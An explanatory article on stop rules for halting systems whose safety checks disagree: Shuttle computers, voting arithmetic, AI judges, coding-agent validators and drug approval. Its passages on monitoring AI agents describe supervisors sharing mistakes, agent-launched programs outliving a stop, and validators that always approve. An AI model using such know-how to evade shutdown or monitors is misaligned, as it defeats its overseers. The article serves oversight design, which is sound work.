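# When to suspend a system because its independent safety checks disagree

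## What does it mean to stop a system when its checks disagree?

Operators of nuclear reactors, railways, chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft usually rely on several judgements about whether a system is safe to run, from sources such as duplicated sensors, computers that repeat each other's calculations, inspectors and outside reviewers. Developers of advanced AI models now do much the same before they release a model. Some of these judgements will conflict, and somebody has to decide, preferably in advance, how much conflict is enough to justify stopping the system.

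The first launch of the US Space Shuttle, planned for 10 April 1981, ran into this kind of conflict. Four of the Shuttle's five computers ran identical flight software from IBM. The fifth ran a backup program from a different company, Rockwell, so that one programming mistake could not disable all five. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) gives a senior NASA software engineer's account. About 20 minutes before the scheduled liftoff, the backup failed to synchronise with the four primary computers. The fault was in the primaries, but they had run without trouble for almost 30 hours, and everyone assumed the backup was at fault. When technicians switched on the first computer the day before, an error in its start-up calculation, which had a 1 in 67 chance of occurring, had put almost all processing in all four primaries one cycle late. A few data requests still went out on time,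 so they appeared one cycle early to the backup. The backup program was designed to ignore any data line that carried unexpected traffic, so it was ignoring two of the four critical groups of lines.

Controllers reset the computers to their earlier mode, and communication came back. According to NASA's *40 Years Ago*, Randy Stone, the officer responsible for the data systems, still reported "no-go" because he could not explain the fault and could not rule out its return in flight. It returned at the next change of mode, and the flight director called off the launch attempt. The Shuttle flew two days later, after engineers had cleared the fault by restarting the computers and had a way to test for it. The full explanation came about eight hours after liftoff.

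A *check* is any test, sensor, reviewer or evaluator that gives a verdict on whether a system is safe, and an *objection* is a verdict that it is not. A *stop rule* specifies in advance which combinations of verdicts suspend the system. A *suspension* is a temporary halt, whole or partial, that ends when stated conditions are met. Many stop rules count objections. Under a *k-out-of-n rule*, the system stops when at least k of n checks object, and engineers write "2oo3" for two out of three. Some papers count approvals instead, which causes confusion. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives a conversion for industrial shutdown systems, in which a k-out-of-n rule for stopping is an (n − k + 1)-out-of-n rule for carrying on. With three checks, if one objection stops the system, all three checks must approve before it proceeds, and if it takes two objections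 to stop it, two approvals are enough.

A stop rule can go wrong in two ways. A *false stop*, which engineers also call a spurious trip or nuisance trip, suspends a system that was safe. A *miss* fails to stop a system that was unsafe. Both terms refer to the true condition of the system, regardless of what the people in charge could reasonably have known at the time. In the case of the Shuttle delay, the true condition depends on what counts as the system. Garman later wrote that the bug "certainly wasn't flight critical", and if the system is only the primary computers, the delay was a false stop. But the launch rules required a working backup, and if the system includes that backup, the stop was correct. A stop rule therefore needs a written statement of what its checks certify.

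### Three kinds of disagreement

The simplest disagreements arise between redundant channels, which are copies of a component that should produce the same value from the same input. According to Butler's *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (2008), if the channels share synchronised clocks and identical inputs, healthy ones match bit for bit, so any difference indicates a fault. Without synchronisation, the channels sample their sensors at slightly different moments, so even healthy ones constantly differ a little. The designer then has to choose how large a difference counts as disagreement. This threshold must be loose enough to avoid false alarms but tight enough to catch faults, and Butler warns that finding the right level takes extensive testing.

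Evaluators can also disagree on the same question. Two reviewers may reach opposite conclusions about whether an AI model is safe to release, even if neither review is faulty, because they saw different evidence, used different methods or applied different standards. Counting only their verdicts discards most of what could be learned from the disagreement. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) proposes that several supervisors, human or AI, assess the actions of an AI agent under test (a model that plans and uses tools by itself). The supervisors can work separately before comparing findings. When a human has to judge, Lu wants that person to have the supporting evidence, the assumptions and the points of disagreement.

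When checks measure different things, a pass from one and a failure from another need not conflict. In Lu's example, an agent uses a command tool to upload a message to a shared software repository. One supervisor may correctly find that the action is within the agent's permissions, while another correctly finds that the message opens a line of communication between agents that should be working separately, which makes the action unsafe even though it is permitted.

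The distinction matters because voting suits only some of these cases. It makes good sense for redundant channels and some sense for evaluators of the same question. It is a mistake for checks of different things, because passing other checks, however many, is no reason to discount one failure. On the launch pad, a four-to-one vote would have identified the wrong computer as faulty. The agreement of the four primaries was good evidence that none of them had broken down individually, but it was no evidence either way about whether all four were running late.

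### Detecting a fault and identifying it

When two channels that should match disagree, at least one is wrong. The mismatch does not show which one, as Florida State University's lecture notes *N-Modular Redundancy* point out. For some purposes, detecting the fault is enough. Butler describes the self-checking pair, in which two processors receive the same input and a comparator blocks the output whenever their results differ. The block may cover a single output or be permanent, and designers often add a counter so that one brief disturbance does not permanently shut down a healthy pair. Such a pair can stop safely without anyone knowing which processor failed, but it cannot keep operating.

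With a third channel, the system can continue. The standard arrangement has three copies and a voter that takes the value on which at least two agree. Lyons and Vanderkulk studied it in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* by simulating component failures on an IBM 704 computer. If one copy differs, it is probably the faulty one, because one failure is much more likely than two failures that give the same wrong answer. The voter overrules that copy, and the output stays correct.

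Voting can identify a faulty computer only while enough voters remain. The Shuttle's designers wanted full operation after one failure and a safe return after a second. They chose four primary computers because, as Garman put it, "It takes three to vote", so a system that must still vote after losing one computer has to start with four. Hitt and Mulcare (2001) note in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* that once only two inputs remain, the voter can detect a further failure but cannot locate it. An even number of voters can also split evenly if a faulty one stays in the vote. In Butler's example, four processors decide whether to release a parachute. The two good ones report that it should open, the two faulty ones report that it should not, and the voting logic could easily pick the wrong answer.

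A majority vote can also wrongly identify a healthy channel as faulty. In another of Butler's examples, a sensor reading of 177 reaches three processors through three input units. One unit sends 176 to every processor and another sends 177. The third unit is faulty and sends 207 to the first processor, 7 to the second and 107 to the third. Each processor takes the middle of its three values, so the first gets 177 and the other two get 176. All three processors work perfectly, yet the first will look faulty in later votes. A design needs four electrically and physically separate units to withstand one fault of this type, though the fourth can be a very simple circuit.

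A rule that stops a system only when its checks disagree offers no protection when they all make the same error. If two channels agree, either both are right or both have failed in the same way, and comparing them can't show which. When one cause makes several checks fail together, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. The Shuttle's primary computers stayed in step with one another for about 30 hours while nearly everything they did was a cycle late, because the first computer had passed its bad timing on to the rest. The fault came to light because one of the five computers ran different software. Lu concludes that "agreement alone does not establish safety" among supervisors of AI agents, because they may rely on the same incorrect information.

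### What stopping involves

Stopping a system before release withholds something nobody depends on yet, while stopping it during operation takes away something already in use. The Shuttle delay was a stop before release and lasted two days. If the primary computers and the backup had fallen out of step in flight, the crew would have had to choose between them. Garman says the normal choice was to stay with the primaries, because the crew could not switch back to them from the backup. Even on the ground, the distinction between the two kinds of stop was not quite clear, because on the Friday morning the computers were already helping to manage a fully fuelled vehicle. The obvious cure was to turn them off and on again, but that had to wait until that night.

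Lu draws a similar contrast for AI systems. During a test, evaluators may let an expected failure continue in a contained environment to see what follows, and stop only if containment is threatened or the test reaches its agreed limits. During deployment, the operator blocks unsafe activity, then escalates, suspends the system or shuts it down, depending on how severe the risk is. Monitoring during deployment must also limit unnecessary interruptions.

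The consequences of stopping a system depend mainly on whether it has a *safe state*, a condition in which it can do no harm, such as a shut-down reactor or a halted train. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz calls a system *fail-safe* if it detects its own failures and quickly reaches such a state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) collects this and other usages of the term, which can also mean "designed not to fail". A *fail-operational* system keeps its full function after a fault. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) places systems that continue at reduced capacity between fail-safe and fail-operational ones. An aircraft cannot halt in flight, so its essential controls have to be fail-operational at least until it lands.

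A machine may have a safe state for some of its functions but not for others. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a BMW design with two channels, each able to drive the car. Both channels have brakes and power steering, but only the main one has the drive unit, because the drive unit can safely shut down while the car is moving and the brakes and steering can't. Moving to a supposedly safe state can also cause harm. Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that inflates for no reason while the car is moving.

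Where no safe state exists, a simpler system, an older version or a human operator has to take over as a *fallback*. A fallback is useful only if it is ready. The Shuttle's backup tracked the flight by reading data that the primaries fetched, so it could stay current for only a short time after they failed, and astronauts trained to decide quickly whether to switch to it. Butler argues that a backup should never be able to take control by itself, since a faulty backup could then displace a healthy primary system. Under Lu's scheme for AI agents, if a service must continue, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops.

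It can be unclear whether an AI agent has stopped, because programs it started, tasks it scheduled and work it handed to other agents can keep running without it. Lu describes a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent triggers new activity. A complete stop requires cancelling the related work and revoking its access permissions, then independently checking that nothing is still running.

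### A worked example

Stop rules are easier to compare with a fixed set of illustrative numbers. Suppose three checks examine each candidate system before release. Each check wrongly objects to 5% of safe systems and wrongly passes 10% of unsafe ones, and 2% of the candidates are unsafe. The share of unsafe candidates does not depend on the checks.

Of 10,000 candidate systems, 200 are unsafe and 9,800 are safe. One check on its own flags 180 of the unsafe systems, misses the other 20, and wrongly flags 490 safe ones. So only 180 of its 670 flags, about 27%, are correct, even though it classifies about 95% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones correctly. Most of its flags are wrong because safe systems greatly outnumber unsafe ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

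By the same arithmetic, two checks will disagree on about 931 safe systems and 36 unsafe ones. The disagreement alone does not show which check is wrong, but at these error rates the check that objects is wrong about 96 times in 100. Whether to overrule it is a separate question, because letting one unsafe system through may do far more harm than holding back many safe ones.

These results assume that every system is either safe or unsafe, and that all the checks test for the same thing with equal error rates. They also assume that the checks' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one check on a given system doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Real checks often violate this independence assumption. The example also covers only a single decision about each system. For equipment that runs continuously, engineers instead count false stops per year, which Lundteigen and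 Rausand commonly treat as random events that occur at a constant average rate.

We can calculate the error rates only if we eventually learn which systems were safe. This is hardest to learn for systems that a stop rule held back, because a system that never ran has no operating record to show whether the objection was right.

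## How does the number of objections required change the errors?

Requiring more objections before suspending a system reduces false stops but increases misses. The size of each change depends on how many checks there are and how often each one is wrong, and it is easy to calculate if the checks make their errors independently.

In the running example, suppose that one objection from any of the three checks stops the system. A system then gets through only if all three checks pass it. Each check passes a safe system with probability 0.95, so all three pass it with probability 0.95³, or about 85.7%, and the rule wrongly stops about 14.3% of safe systems. Each check wrongly passes an unsafe system with probability 0.1, so all three pass it with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%.

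If stopping takes two objections, a false stop requires at least two checks to be wrong about the same safe system. There are three ways for exactly two checks to object, each with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, and one way for all three to object, with probability 0.05³. The probability of a false stop is therefore about 0.7%. An unsafe system keeps running if at least two checks wrongly pass it, which has probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

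The general formulas extend this counting to any number of checks. Let *a* be the probability that a check wrongly objects to a safe system and *b* the probability that it wrongly passes an unsafe one. C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j checks out of n. Under a k-out-of-n rule:

False stop rate = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × aʲ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Miss rate = the sum, for j from n − k + 1 to n, of C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ

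The second sum starts at n − k + 1 because a system needs at least that many passes to keep running. Both sums are tails of the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. According to *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013), the best way to combine the verdicts of identical, independent detectors is a k-out-of-n rule, so counting the verdicts is enough and the designer only has to choose k.

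The table applies the formulas to the 10,000 candidates of the running example, of which 9,800 are safe and 200 unsafe.

| Stop rule | False stop rate | Miss rate | Safe systems stopped | Unsafe systems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check on its own | 5% | 10% | 490 | 20 |
| One objection out of three | 14.3% | 0.1% | 1,398 | 0.2 |
| Two objections out of three | 0.7% | 2.8% | 71 | 5.6 |
| Three objections out of three | 0.01% | 27.1% | 1.2 | 54.2 |

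Both kinds of error are less common under the two-objection rule than with a single check, because each requires two mistakes instead of one. This holds for any error rate below 50%, but above that, voting produces more errors than a single check.

Among the three-check rules, reducing one error always increases the other, but by very different amounts. Requiring two objections instead of one avoids suspending about 1,327 safe systems and lets through 5.4 more unsafe ones, or roughly 246 fewer safe systems suspended for each extra miss. Requiring three instead of two avoids suspending only 70 more safe systems and lets through almost 49 more unsafe ones, or fewer than two for each extra miss. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is and how common unsafe systems are.

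Economists have described the same trade-off in organisations that choose projects. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) points out that when a committee of fixed size requires a larger consensus, it accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

### Tolerance for silent checks and for false alarms

Swapping *a* and *b* and replacing k with n − k + 1 turns either formula into the other. The conversion between stopping rules and approval rules relies on this duality, which also shows how many broken checks a rule can withstand.

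A k-out-of-n rule still catches an unsafe system if up to n − k checks wrongly stay silent, and it still leaves a safe system running if up to k − 1 checks wrongly object. Lundteigen and Rausand tabulate both numbers for industrial shutdown systems. With four sensors, a one-objection rule tolerates three silent sensors but no false alarms. A two-objection rule tolerates two silent sensors and one false alarm, and a three-objection rule tolerates one silent sensor and two false alarms. The two tolerances always add up to n − 1, so adding a sensor raises the total by one, and the choice of k determines which tolerance increases.

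The same pair of limits appears in other fields. *Optimal system size for k-out-of-n systems with competing failure modes* (1991) states them for components that can fail open or closed. *Average Error Probability in Wireless Sensor Networks with Imperfect Sensing and Communication* (2015) states them for the two extreme rules, in which one sensor or every sensor must object.

One of the three checks in the running example could break completely and give the same verdict on every system, while the other two keep their usual error rates.

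| Stop rule | One check always objects: false stops | Misses | One check always passes: false stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One objection out of three | 100% | 0% | 9.75% | 1% |
| Two objections out of three | 9.75% | 1% | 0.25% | 19% |
| Three objections out of three | 0.25% | 19% | 0% | 100% |

If one objection is enough to stop the system, a check that always objects will stop it every time. If all three checks must object, the system will never stop when one of them never objects. Only the two-objection rule still works in both cases, though a check that always objects raises its false stops more than tenfold, and a check that never objects raises its misses almost sevenfold.

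### Adding more checks

If one objection is enough to stop a system, each additional check increases the chance of stopping a safe one. Each check clears 95% of safe systems, so the share that passes all n checks is 0.95ⁿ. False stops therefore rise from 5% of safe systems with one check to 14.3% with three and 40.1% with ten. With fourteen checks, the rule stops more than half of all safe systems.

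Three checks under this rule miss only 0.2 of the 200 unsafe systems on average. Going from three checks to ten can therefore prevent at most 0.2 more misses on average, but it stops about 2,535 more safe systems.

An organisation that wants more checks can raise the number of objections required. With ten checks and a four-objection rule, the formulas give a false stop rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of about 1 in 110,000. Real checks will usually do worse than this, because their errors tend to coincide. Another option is to raise each check's threshold for objecting. Keeping false stops at 5% with ten checks and a one-objection rule requires each check to wrongly object to no more than about 0.5% of safe systems. But a higher threshold will normally make each check miss more unsafe systems.

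Checks also differ in quality, and under a one-objection rule the check with the most false alarms adds the most false stops. If one of the three checks in the example wrongly objected to 20% of safe systems instead of 5%, false stops would rise from 14.3% to 27.8% under the one-objection rule, and from 0.7% to 2.2% under the two-objection rule. The binomial formulas no longer apply directly when error rates differ. *On Generalized Optimal Hard Decision Fusion* (2017) instead multiplies the probabilities of the individual verdicts to get the probability of each possible pattern of verdicts.

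A simple count of objections is also no longer the best summary. In the example, an unsafe system is 18 times as likely as a safe one to draw an objection from one of the better checks (90% against 5%), but only 4.5 times as likely to draw one from the noisy check (90% against 20%). A good stop rule would therefore give the noisy check's objections less weight.

### Votes among AI judges

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how different vote thresholds perform when AI models check the work of other AI models. They asked two older models to judge mathematical proofs whose correctness was already known. Each model judged every proof 64 times, and the researchers repeatedly drew 16 of those verdicts to compare voting rules. Rejecting a correct proof corresponds to a false stop, and accepting an incorrect one to a miss.

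Rejecting a proof after one objection in 16 wrongly rejected more than 10% of the correct proofs in two of the three problem sets, whichever model did the judging. This fits the formula, since 16 independent verdicts would stay under 10% only if each were wrong on fewer than 0.7% of correct proofs. Requiring all 16 verdicts to be objections caught only 20% to 35% of the incorrect proofs in those two sets. The best threshold that wrongly rejected no more than 5% of correct proofs caught 36% to 58% of the incorrect ones.

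These last figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked each threshold using the same proofs they tested it on. For one model, they also chose the threshold using 100 separate correct proofs, with enough margin to be fairly confident of staying within the 5% limit. The only voting threshold that qualified never rejected anything. With a 10% limit, the rule required 15 objections out of 16 and caught 29% of the incorrect proofs.

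Nie and colleagues also found that adding verdicts soon stopped helping. With the same model and a 5% limit, the share of incorrect proofs caught in one set was 41.4% with 16 verdicts and 39.7% with 64. Repeated verdicts from one model tend to repeat its mistakes, whereas independent verdicts would have kept improving the result.

The right threshold can be well below half when the checks seldom object. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 AI models judge AI-written feedback on students' faulty Python programs, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically recognised less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A rule that rejected feedback after four objections caught 30.9% and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. This rule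 still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback, and the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

When a rule already requires most checks to approve, requiring one more can greatly reduce the number of accepted outputs without making them more accurate. *VERDICT* (2026) compares levels of agreement among four programs that read chemical structures from images in documents. When at least two programs had to agree, 81.7% of the images had an accepted reading, and 88.8% of those readings were correct. Requiring three to agree reduced coverage to 52.1% and raised accuracy to 98.5%. Requiring all four cut coverage by more than half, to 22.4%, and accuracy was about the same, at 98.3%. That last accuracy figure is based on only 59 images, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

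### A simulation of four approval policies

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) proposes a language for teams developing software with AI agents that write the code. A team can use it to specify which reviewers, or validators, must examine a piece of work and how to combine their verdicts. A validator can return a pass, a warning or a "blocker". A warning marks a problem that an agent can try to repair. A blocker marks one that only a person can resolve, and it stops the work whatever the other validators conclude.

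The team then chooses one of four policies, which set how many validators must pass the work. "Any" requires one pass, "majority" more than half, "quorum" about two-thirds, and "unanimous" all of them. Under "unanimous", a single objection is therefore enough to stop the work, and a warning counts as an objection. Under "any", work without a blocker is stopped only if every validator withholds a pass.

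To compare the four policies, the researchers fed randomly generated verdicts into the program that applies the policies. They ran 25,000 trials with three validators at each level of validator accuracy from 50% to 100%. No person or AI model reviewed code in these trials, so the results show only how the policies behave under assumed error rates. The paper also reports tests on real programming tasks, but those tests did not compare the policies. They used one validator, whose objections could send work back for repair but could never stop it outright.

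The first two result columns below give the simulated rates when validators were 50% accurate. The last two are calculated from the simulated rates, as explained below the table, and show what would happen if a blocker counted only as a withheld pass.

| Policy | Good work refused | Bad work approved | Good work refused, no blocker veto | Bad work approved, no blocker veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
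| Any | 52.5% | 10.5% | 12.5% | 57.8% |
| Majority | 64.9% | 6.1% | 50% | 15.6% |
| Quorum and unanimous | 87.6% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.6% |

The quorum and unanimous policies give the same results because the program multiplies three validators by 0.67, gets 2.01 and rounds up to three. With an exact two-thirds, the quorum policy would require two passes and match the majority policy. A team that uses a fractional threshold with a small panel should therefore check how many votes the threshold requires after rounding.

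Even the loosest policy, "any", refused 52.5% of the good work, mostly because of blockers. The simulated rates imply that each validator passed about 50% of good tasks, gave warnings on 30% and blocked 20%. The chance that none of three validators blocks a good task is 0.8³, or about 51%, so blockers alone stop the other 49% before the policy has any effect. In the simulation, blockers accounted for 49.7 of the 52.5 percentage points, and too few passes accounted for the other 2.8.

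Under every policy, a single blocker vetoes the work. If each of *n* validators wrongly blocks a share *w* of good work, every policy refuses at least 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ of it, and this minimum rises with every validator added. The veto also prevents many misses. Without it, "any" would refuse only 12.5% of good work but approve 57.8% of bad work. Under "unanimous", the veto changes neither rate, because a warning is already enough to withhold approval.

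The assumption that validators are right only half the time is deliberately harsh. If blockers made up the same share of wrong verdicts on good work, validators with 90% accuracy would each wrongly block 4% of that work, and three of them would stop about 12% under every policy. Even the validators with 50% accuracy were not purely guessing, since the simulated rates imply that they passed only about 25% of bad tasks, half the rate at which they passed good ones.

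The simulation also exposed an error in an early version of the program, which counted warnings as passes. Any work without a blocker therefore had a full set of passes and satisfied even the unanimous policy, so all four policies gave identical results. A stop rule has to specify how to count a qualified verdict, such as a warning, as well as how many verdicts it needs.

### Validators that always give the same verdict

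In another simulation, with five validators and 70% accuracy, Prifti and colleagues replaced one to five of the validators with ones that ignored the work and always gave the same verdict. They call these validators adversarial, but a broken validator would have the same effect.

The unanimous policy was the most robust to validators that always approve. It approved less than 1% of bad work with two of them, 2.2% with three and 14.8% with four. With two, the majority policy approved 2.2% of bad work and the quorum policy 1.2%. The "any" policy approved 0.8% with one.

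That last figure is low only because the four honest validators in the simulation could still block bad work. Each failed to do so 30% of the time, so all four failed together with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Under a plain count of passes, one validator that always approves would satisfy the "any" policy every time, just as one check that always passes disables a rule that needs all three to object.

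In the opposite case, one validator that always blocked was enough to stop all good work under all four policies. A plain majority vote among five validators would tolerate two such validators. The blocker removes that tolerance, and no choice of policy can restore it.

Prifti and colleagues accept this drawback because a false block is visible. The work stops with a record of which validator blocked it and why, so a person can review the decision, whereas bad work that gets through may go unnoticed. Their language also lets a team limit a suspect validator to warnings. They count the burden of a false block as one human decision, which is reasonable for an occasional mistake. But a validator that blocks everything requires a decision on every task until someone limits it to warnings, after which it can't block bad work either.

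## Where should the threshold be set, given what each error costs?

How many objections should stop a system depends on how much worse a miss is than a false stop. Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, given all the verdicts so far. Let *F* be the cost of a false stop and *M* the cost of a miss, each compared with what the right decision would have cost. Stopping wastes F if the system was safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Carrying on costs M if the system was unsafe, so its expected cost is p × M. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

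p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds that the system is unsafe. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false stop, the operator should stop the system once those odds exceed 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%. About 99 in 100 systems at that threshold are safe, but stopping them all costs no more than letting them all run. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so both can be measured in any common unit, such as money, injuries or days of lost service.

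You can find the odds that a system is unsafe by starting with how common unsafe systems are and multiplying by a *likelihood ratio* for each verdict. This ratio is how many times as likely an unsafe system is to get that verdict as a safe one. In the running example, 2% of candidates are unsafe, so the starting odds are 1 to 49. Each check objects to 90% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones, so an objection multiplies the odds by 18. It passes 10% of unsafe systems and 95% of safe ones, so a pass divides the odds by 9.5. One objection and two passes give 1/49 × 18 ÷ 9.5 ÷ 9.5, or odds of about 1 to 246, so this system is less likely to be unsafe than an unchecked one, despite the objection.

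| Verdicts from three checks | Probability that the system is unsafe | Stopping pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| No objections | 0.002% | 42,000 false stops |
| One objection, two passes | 0.4% | 246 false stops |
| Two objections, one pass | 41% | 1.4 false stops |
| Three objections | 99.2% | 0.008 false stops |

If a miss is as bad as 1.4 to 246 false stops, the operator should require two objections before suspending the system. Between 246 and about 42,000, one objection is enough. Above that, even three passes are too little evidence to run the system. The error counts for 10,000 candidates give the same figure of 246.

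If a miss is as bad as 100 false stops, the two-objection rule does less harm: over the 10,000 candidates, its errors are equivalent to 631 false stops, against 1,418 for the one-objection rule. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false stops, the totals are 5,671 for the two-objection rule and 1,598 for the one-objection rule, so the one-objection rule does less harm.

The right threshold depends as much on the share of candidates that are unsafe as on how bad each error is. If 10% of candidates were unsafe instead of 2%, a system with one objection and two passes would have a 2.2% chance of being unsafe, and stopping it would be better if a miss were more than 45 times as bad as a false stop. A stop rule that suits routine updates may therefore be too lax for a new kind of system, even if the checks work equally well on both.

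### Checks of unequal quality

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out how to combine yes-or-no verdicts from detectors of different quality. Each verdict contributes the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive for an objection and negative for a pass. The operator adds up the contributions and stops the system if

sum of the contributions > log(F / M) − log(starting odds)

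This is the expected-cost rule again, with logarithms turning the multiplication into addition.

Suppose again that one of the three checks is noisy, so its objection multiplies the odds by only 4.5. If it is the only check to object, stopping is worthwhile only when a miss is more than 983 times as bad as a false stop. If the only objection comes from one of the better checks, that threshold falls to 207. An operator who considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false stop should therefore stop for a lone objection from a better check but not for one from the noisy check, a distinction that a rule based only on the number of objections can't make.

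A pass also carries less weight when it comes from a check that rarely objects. Most of the AI judges that Jain and colleagues tested rarely objected. If a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback, an objection multiplies the odds that the feedback is invalid by 6.25, while a pass divides them by only 1.28, so one objection outweighs seven passes. This helps explain why a threshold of four objections out of 14 worked better than requiring a majority.

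Calculating the weights requires error rates, which operators often don't know. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* estimates them without knowing the right answers, by comparing each detector with the combined decision of the others. But a detector that is right loses weight when the others share a mistake. Chair and Varshney's rule also assumes that detectors make errors independently, though *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends it with terms for correlation.

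Choosing the checks' own thresholds together with the stop rule is much harder. With five checks, there are 7,581 possible stop rules under which an extra objection never turns a stop into a go-ahead, and the designer would have to find the best thresholds for each. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) notes that designers commonly give identical sensors identical thresholds. This is not always the best choice, but it often loses little or no accuracy.

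### When to pay for another check

An operator can also get more evidence before deciding. In the running example, the first two checks disagree about 967 of the 10,000 candidates, of which 931 are safe and 36 unsafe. If one miss is as bad as 100 false stops and the operator must decide at once, the better choice is to stop all 967, which produces 931 false stops. A third check would flag about 47 of the safe systems and pass an average of 3.6 of the unsafe ones. If the operator follows its results, the errors are as bad as about 407 false stops. The third check therefore saves about 0.54 of a false stop per disputed candidate, and it is worth running if the burden of running it is smaller than that.

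Even an accurate check has no value if its result cannot change the decision. When one check has objected and another has passed, the system should stop whatever the third check finds if a miss is more than 246 times as bad as a false stop. If a miss is less than 1.4 times as bad, the system should run whatever the third check finds. The third check is most valuable when the first two leave the decision evenly balanced, which happens here when a miss is about 26 times as bad as a false stop. It is then worth as much as avoiding about 0.82 of a false stop.

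By the same reasoning, the operator can run fewer tests without changing any decision. Under a two-objection rule, the third check matters only when the first two disagree, so the operator can run it on only 967 of the 10,000 candidates.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed this idea into a general method, the *sequential probability ratio test*, in the 1940s. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios as results arrive and decides as soon as the product crosses an upper or lower boundary. The upper boundary is roughly (1 − target miss rate) / target false stop rate, and the lower one is roughly target miss rate / (1 − target false stop rate). For 1% false stops and 5% misses, the boundaries are 95 and about 1/20. In the running example, two objections give a product of 324, so the tester suspends the system. Two passes give 1/90, so the tester releases it. One of each gives 1.9, so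 testing continues.

A simple approximation is to keep adding checks until one verdict leads the other by two. At the running example's error rates, this wrongly stops 0.3% of safe systems and misses 1.2% of unsafe ones, compared with 0.7% and 2.8% for the fixed panel of three with a two-objection rule. The sequential version also uses fewer checks, 2.2 on average instead of three. About 1% of safe systems would need more than four, however, so the operator must have several in reserve. Each check must also be independent of the others. Asking the same AI judge again would add little, as Nie and colleagues found.

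When checks run one after another, the operator must decide whether later checks should receive the earlier verdicts. Viswanathan and Varshney show that with two detectors, passing the first's verdict to the second is at least as good as having both report separately, if each arrangement is optimally designed. With many detectors, separate reporting is better, because the chance of a miss falls much more slowly as detectors are added to a chain.

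### A cost-based threshold for approving drugs

Drug regulators face a similar choice. Approving an ineffective drug is the equivalent of a miss, and rejecting an effective one is the equivalent of a false stop. Clinical trials usually limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5% and aim for about an 80% chance of approving an effective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that these numbers came from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Rejecting a good product in a factory does far less harm than withholding an effective drug from people with a fatal disease.

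The alternative starts by assigning each error a value for the harm it does to patients. It also counts harm to trial participants, who are exposed to ineffective treatment if the drug doesn't work. The method then assigns a prior probability to the drug being effective, and chooses the trial size and approval threshold together to minimise the expected harm. A drug for 100,000 future patients therefore justifies a larger trial than one for 10,000.

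*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) used US data on the burden of disease to calculate thresholds for 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. Patients have so few alternatives that trying a useless drug harms them much less than missing a useful one. For prostate cancer, the best limit was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than usual. An earlier working paper version put the limit at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

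These results depend on whose losses the calculation includes. A patient dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a drug company that could be sued over them. The model also assumes that every ineffective drug has harmful side effects, a worst case that favours stricter limits.

The same calculation also works backwards. If a regulator uses 2.5% for every disease, we can work out how much worse one error must be than the other for that limit to be best. Montazerhodjat and Lo conclude that current standards put more weight on keeping out ineffective drugs than on letting in effective ones. An operator can check a stop rule the same way. In the running example, requiring two objections out of three makes sense only if a miss is between 1.4 and 246 times as bad as a false stop, so it is the wrong rule if the people responsible think a miss is a thousand times as bad.

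The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has partly moved away from a uniform limit on false positives. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) discusses the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine prior evidence with trial results. Under the draft, a trial that starts from an informative prior no longer has to meet the usual limit.

### Setting a threshold from data

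Two studies from 2026 base their thresholds on measured behaviour and leave out explicit costs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses existing human practice as the standard. A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The one in this paper covers a pilot system for evaluating bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently, and the pilot replaced one of them with an AI model. Since no bid has a known correct score, the researchers measured disagreement instead of error.

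On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and the AI model 2.8% of the time. Both figures were below the 5% acceptance limit, and the researchers concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

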